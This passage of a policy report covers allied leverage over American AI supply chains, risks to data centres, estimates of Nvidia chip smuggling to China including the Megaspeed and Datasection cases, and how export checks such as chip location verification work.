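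| Canada | Electricity, uranium and other minerals | Hours for electricity, a year or more for uranium | Lost export income and American tariffs |

The Netherlands appears to have overwhelming leverage through ASML's lithography machines, but it would struggle to use it against the United States alone. TSMC makes nearly all of America's AI chips in Taiwan, so an embargo on factories in Arizona would barely affect Nvidia. To stop Nvidia's supply, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from servicing machines in Taiwan, and Europe would then lose its chips as well. Germany has even less leverage, because Zeiss sells its lithography optics to ASML, inside the EU's single market, so Berlin would need Dutch cooperation to make a threat.

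Japan could act fastest, because chip factories use photoresists continuously and cannot stockpile them for years. But an embargo on photoresists would also stop Japan's own supply of AI chips from Taiwan, unless Japan could limit it to American factories. South Korea's search for new suppliers after 2019 also suggests that the threat would be weaker the second time.

Britain's leverage is the least certain. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that work alongside the GPUs in many AI servers, but SoftBank owns most of it and its shares trade in New York. Liu and Turobov found that a third of the supply chain's 137 elements do not appear in any of 117 official documents on AI policy. Some governments may therefore not know what leverage they have.

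Ontario has already tried using exports as leverage against the United States. On 10 March 2025 it imposed a 25 percent surcharge on electricity exports to three American states. It suspended the surcharge the next day, after President Trump threatened to double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. The surcharge could have hurt those states quickly, but the tariffs would have hurt Ontario more.

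China's control of rare earths helped it get a US export ban lifted in 2025. It restricted rare-earth exports in April, and some carmakers abroad soon had to stop production. The United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the ban in July as part of a deal to restore rare-earth supplies. China had a near-monopoly on something factories needed within weeks, and it was willing to accept the consequences of withholding it. No other G7 government has shown that it would withhold vital supplies from the United States, and an ally that depends on American troops has good reason not to.

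Even a credible threat of retaliation would work too slowly to help a hospital that lost its AI system overnight. A domestic reserve could keep the system running for the weeks or months that negotiations need. It would also strengthen the threat, because without a reserve the government's own services could fail before a photoresist embargo had any effect. Even a modest reserve may therefore add more bargaining power than its share of world compute suggests.

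### Do alternatives make suppliers more willing to share?

Some critics of autonomy fear that it would provoke the cut-off it is meant to prevent. An American company that expects to lose its European customers has less reason to lobby for them in Washington or to share technology with a future competitor. The US government may also treat a preference for local suppliers as a trade barrier. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative responded to EU digital rules by threatening fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral and SAP among others.

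The opposite argument is that a supplier gains little by refusing something the customer can get elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis afterwards, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make the two systems work together. American policy towards China also fits this argument. Officials who supported selling Nvidia chips there said the sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology instead of Huawei's.

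The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Britain, which rejects going it alone, lost access to models twice, though its institute's testing skills probably helped it regain early access quickly in the autumn. The EU proposed a law to favour European clouds and still obtained Mythos 5, though only after five months of talks. Neither had a model that could replace the best American ones, so their experience is not a good test of whether a strong alternative would bring better terms.

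A. J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere, which benefits when governments want an alternative, told Axios that they would work with the American system where possible and "build around what we can't". Washington's response will depend partly on how they build. Storing an open-weight model and keeping a thousand spare chips takes almost no business from American companies. A law restricting hospital contracts to European clouds takes much more, so a government that wants both would be wise to have the backup model and chips running before the law takes effect.

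## Do American conditions make allied compute safer?

The United States attaches conditions to AI chips mainly to keep them, and the models that run on them, out of Chinese hands. In the other G7 states, customer checks probably help most, because the best-known case of Chinese use there involved chips rented out by a Japanese company rather than missing chips. Export conditions do little against drones or arson, and a developer's own precautions do more than a licence to prevent model theft.

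### What more sites in allied states would change

| Risk | Effect of more sites in G7 states outside the US | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | A small rise, or a fall if the sites replace ones in countries with weaker controls | Counting chips and checking their location |
| Remote use by restricted companies | A rise, unless operators know who their customers are | Customer identification |
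| Theft of model weights | A rise with every site that holds a copy | Limits on outgoing data and on staff access |
| Sabotage | More targets, but less damage from each attack | Guards, backup power and a second site |
| Military attack | More targets, some of them closer to an enemy, but less damage from each attack | Distance between sites, and air defence |

Extra copies of a model make a service more reliable but the model easier to steal. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n sites does so is

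1 − 0.99^n,

which is 1 percent for one site and 18 percent for 20. Outages work the other way, because users lose the service only if every site fails at once. Two independent sites that are each down 1 percent of the time are both down only 0.01 percent of the time. These percentages are purely illustrative, and real sites share software flaws and suppliers, so their risks are not independent.

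Customers can also leak models, as an employee of one of Mistral's early customers did in January 2024 with a version of an older Mistral model. Operators can slow a thief by limiting outgoing traffic and still serve users, because text answers need little bandwidth. Stored at one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Copying it would take about six hours at one gigabit a second, but about 26 days at 10 megabits a second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025.

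Such measures, including better guards at allied data centres, do not stop distillation, which needs only ordinary access to a model. Axios (2026) reported that the White House's top science official had accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi by distilling Anthropic's technology, probably on Nvidia chips.

The clearest case of a military attack on data centres came in March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Gulf states. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon's Emirati region has three zones so that customers' services can keep running if one is lost, but the strikes impaired two. Sites in Germany are within range of Russian missiles and those in Japan within range of Chinese ones, while the American interior is much harder to reach with conventional weapons.

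Saboteurs need far less. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to about 45,000 households, some of them for four days. A data centre on the same cables would have depended on its diesel supply.

Keeping most compute in the United States has its own dangers. In October 2025 an accidental software fault in Amazon's Virginia region interrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of British banks and the British tax authority. The disruption spread widely because many services depended on that one region. The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so a failure of American grids or networks could do more damage than the loss of any site in Europe. More sites in allied countries would reduce that risk if they could run without American control systems, but many currently could not.

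### How many chips have gone to China

The most thorough estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways and blended the results. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the estimated sales of each, which gave 700,000.

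The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The sellers' side of the model borrows heavily from CNAS (2025), so the agreement between the two groups' estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

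Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro (141,000) and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (111,000). Prosecutors say the Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that arrived there. A plea deal supports the figure for another case, Hao Global in Texas, but that case involved only 1,776 chips.

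Smaller buyers appear in public records. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth less than 1 percent of the sum in the Supermicro case, but C4ADS counted only chips identified in the records.

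The US government has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the Department of Justice (2026). Singapore Law Watch reports that three men in Singapore have faced fraud charges since February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and that one is contesting all the charges.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after disclosing an affair, reportedly with Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. According to the Justice Department's timeline, the Commerce Department had opened an investigation into the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department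 later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List only in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

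The main public evidence of diversion is a gap between the number of GPUs Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI uses, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in transit or in storage.

American officials allege that the network around Alice Huang diverted far more chips to China, about 240,000, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026). That is more than all of Megaspeed's known imports, so if the figure is right, it must include other companies' purchases. Most of the chips were H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, whereas Epoch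 AI assumes that 80 percent of the missing Megaspeed chips were newer B200s. The two allegations may therefore concern largely different chips.

Some officials also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, but no charges against her had been reported by late November. Singapore's own investigation concerns possible false declarations about server purchases, not espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

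On 1 December Jensen Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, said Huang admitted under oath later that day that some Nvidia chips had ended up there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Meeks did not mention Megaspeed in his account of the admission. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall, or did not know, what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

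Nvidia says that Washington never formally warned it about Megaspeed. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate on 17 December. If the department suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and warned none of the company's suppliers, using existing powers sooner might have achieved more than any new condition on allies.

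### Chips that never left Japan

Smuggling estimates leave out chips located abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The best-known example involves Datasection, a Japanese company with about 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, mainly in Japan and Australia. Wccftech reports that contracts worth more than $1.2 billion gave one large customer access to a significant portion of them, and that people familiar with the matter identified the customer to the Financial Times as the Chinese technology company Tencent. The arrangement was legal at the time, according to the OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

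A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 15,000 of them would total 540 million. That is 45 times what a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without affecting its chip supply. Even a tenth of the chips would exceed the limit. If Tencent is still a customer, Datasection's suppliers will need licences.

It can be hard to tell who the final customer is. Almost all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue comes through one intermediary, NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. An inspector who checked only the source of payments would find a Tokyo company. Datasection agreed in May 2026 to buy another 5,080 chips for its first Japanese data centre, so identifying the customer also matters for its future orders.

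### Checking customers, machines and reports

The ownership checks in the November rule require operators to collect company records, trace shareholders and ask who will use the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a system of this kind, the US government cannot enforce its existing policies or learn how Chinese companies get round them. Customers can still lie or resell their access, so operators also need to watch for payments and logins that do not match what the customer told them.

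On a site visit, inspectors can check that the machines exist and compare serial numbers with delivery records, which is how they find a gap like Megaspeed's. But a visit shows only what is there that day, and buyers can prepare for it. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants filled warehouses with dummy servers to deceive auditors. In another case, a $120 million order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted.

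Operators can also send regular reports of how many chips they have and who uses them. These reports cost little but rely on the operators' honesty, though electricity use offers a rough check. At two kilowatts per chip, a site that claims to be running 10,000 new GPUs should draw about 20 megawatts, so a draw of only five would warrant an inspection.

Host governments sometimes add their own checks. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips and 30 days' notice of each shipment. A G7 government could do the same and share the results with Washington.

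### How a signal can show where a chip is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the delay, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

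If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is probably under 500 kilometres. The nearest point in China is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. It could well be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away.

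A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can never seem closer to the server than it is. Putting another computer near the server to reply instead would not help, because that computer lacks the chip's key. A quick reply therefore reliably shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not prove that it is in China, because the network may just be busy.

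The check also cannot identify the building a chip is in. A chip that replies to a server in Paris in 5 milliseconds could be in London or Frankfurt, but not in China. In northern Vietnam, the check would need a much faster reply to be useful, because the Chinese border is so close. Chips without a network connection cannot reply, and an expert who extracted a chip's key could fake its replies.

Most importantly for the G7, a location check cannot show who is using the chip. Datasection's machines would have passed every location check while Tencent trained models on them.

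Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Optional software will mostly reassure people about honest operators, because a smuggler would not install it.

### A small agency with a large job

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 to write rules, handle licences and enforce export controls. It had fewer than 600 staff, probably around 200 of them in enforcement. American goods exports were worth about $2.1 trillion in 2024, and Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were $130.5 billion, nearly 700 times the agency's budget. The goods in the Supermicro case were worth 13 times that budget. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which helps, but it is still very small compared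 with the trade BIS has to police.

The agency had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. It carried out between 1,000 and 1,500 checks on foreign buyers a year, across all controlled products. It could not have regularly visited even the world's large data centres.

Automatic checks would help, but they would also create work. If five million chips were tested for location and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, officials would have 5,000 false alarms to investigate. Many of those chips would be in the same buildings, which would reduce the work, but BIS would still need allied agencies to do much of it.

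### What allies object to, and the replies

Allies complain that they bear the burden of a problem that arises elsewhere. The record on physical smuggling mostly supports them. The known routes run largely through South-East Asia and Hong Kong, and three of the cases on Epoch AI's list (Supermicro, Hao Global and Janford Realtor) involved companies in the United States. Datasection is a strong counterexample on remote access. It therefore makes sense for Washington to reserve frequent inspections for riskier places and to ask G7 operators to identify their customers.

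American sales to China strengthen the objection, as they did in the dispute over the March draft. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule, which allows sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would be more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total number smuggled by the end of 2025. The US government can fairly reply that licensed sales go to buyers it knows and exclude the newest chips.

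Companies also worry that inspections will expose their secrets. An inspector may see how a data centre cools and connects its servers, and a customer list would be valuable to a competitor. American law restricts the release of such information, but the worry is reasonable because the Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad as well as enforcing export controls. An agency in the host country could instead inspect the site and tell BIS only whether it had passed. Location checks reveal even less, because they send only a signature and a time.

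Many buyers fear that a built-in check could become an off switch. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors. A chip can report its location without having a remote shutdown function, but buyers would need proof that the two were separate, such as software that independent experts could examine. After the June cut-off of Anthropic's models, a promise from Washington would probably not be enough. European agencies could also run the servers that test chips in Europe, so that no American company could quietly change the check.

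### Would strict terms push buyers to Huawei?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called export controls "a failure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports his argument that selling widely gets the rest of the world to build on American technology and standards. On this view, if Washington makes American chips too hard to buy, customers will turn to Huawei, and the United States will lose revenue and the ability to set conditions. Nvidia profits from looser rules, but the argument may still be right.

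It depends on Huawei having chips to spare. In 2025 Huawei still relied partly on processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, that TSMC had made earlier. SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months, but expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to have enough capacity to replace it. Making millions of Huawei's Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027.

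High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on Huawei's chip supply. The United States restricts its sale to China, and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT is only beginning to produce it in quantity. Until that changes, Huawei will struggle to supply its customers at home, let alone fill a 100,000-chip data centre in Europe. If CXMT succeeds in 2027 or 2028, Huawei could become a serious exporter.

G7 buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips would face other obstacles. BIS warned in May 2025 that using the chips anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. A German cloud company that bought them might lose access to Nvidia chips. It would also have to rewrite software and persuade its government to trust Chinese hardware, when several European states have spent years removing Huawei equipment from their mobile networks.

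For now, a G7 company that found American terms too strict would be more likely to delay its project or rent from an American cloud than to buy from Huawei. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which face the new licence requirements and have fewer political objections to Chinese equipment, are more likely to become customers once Huawei has chips to sell.
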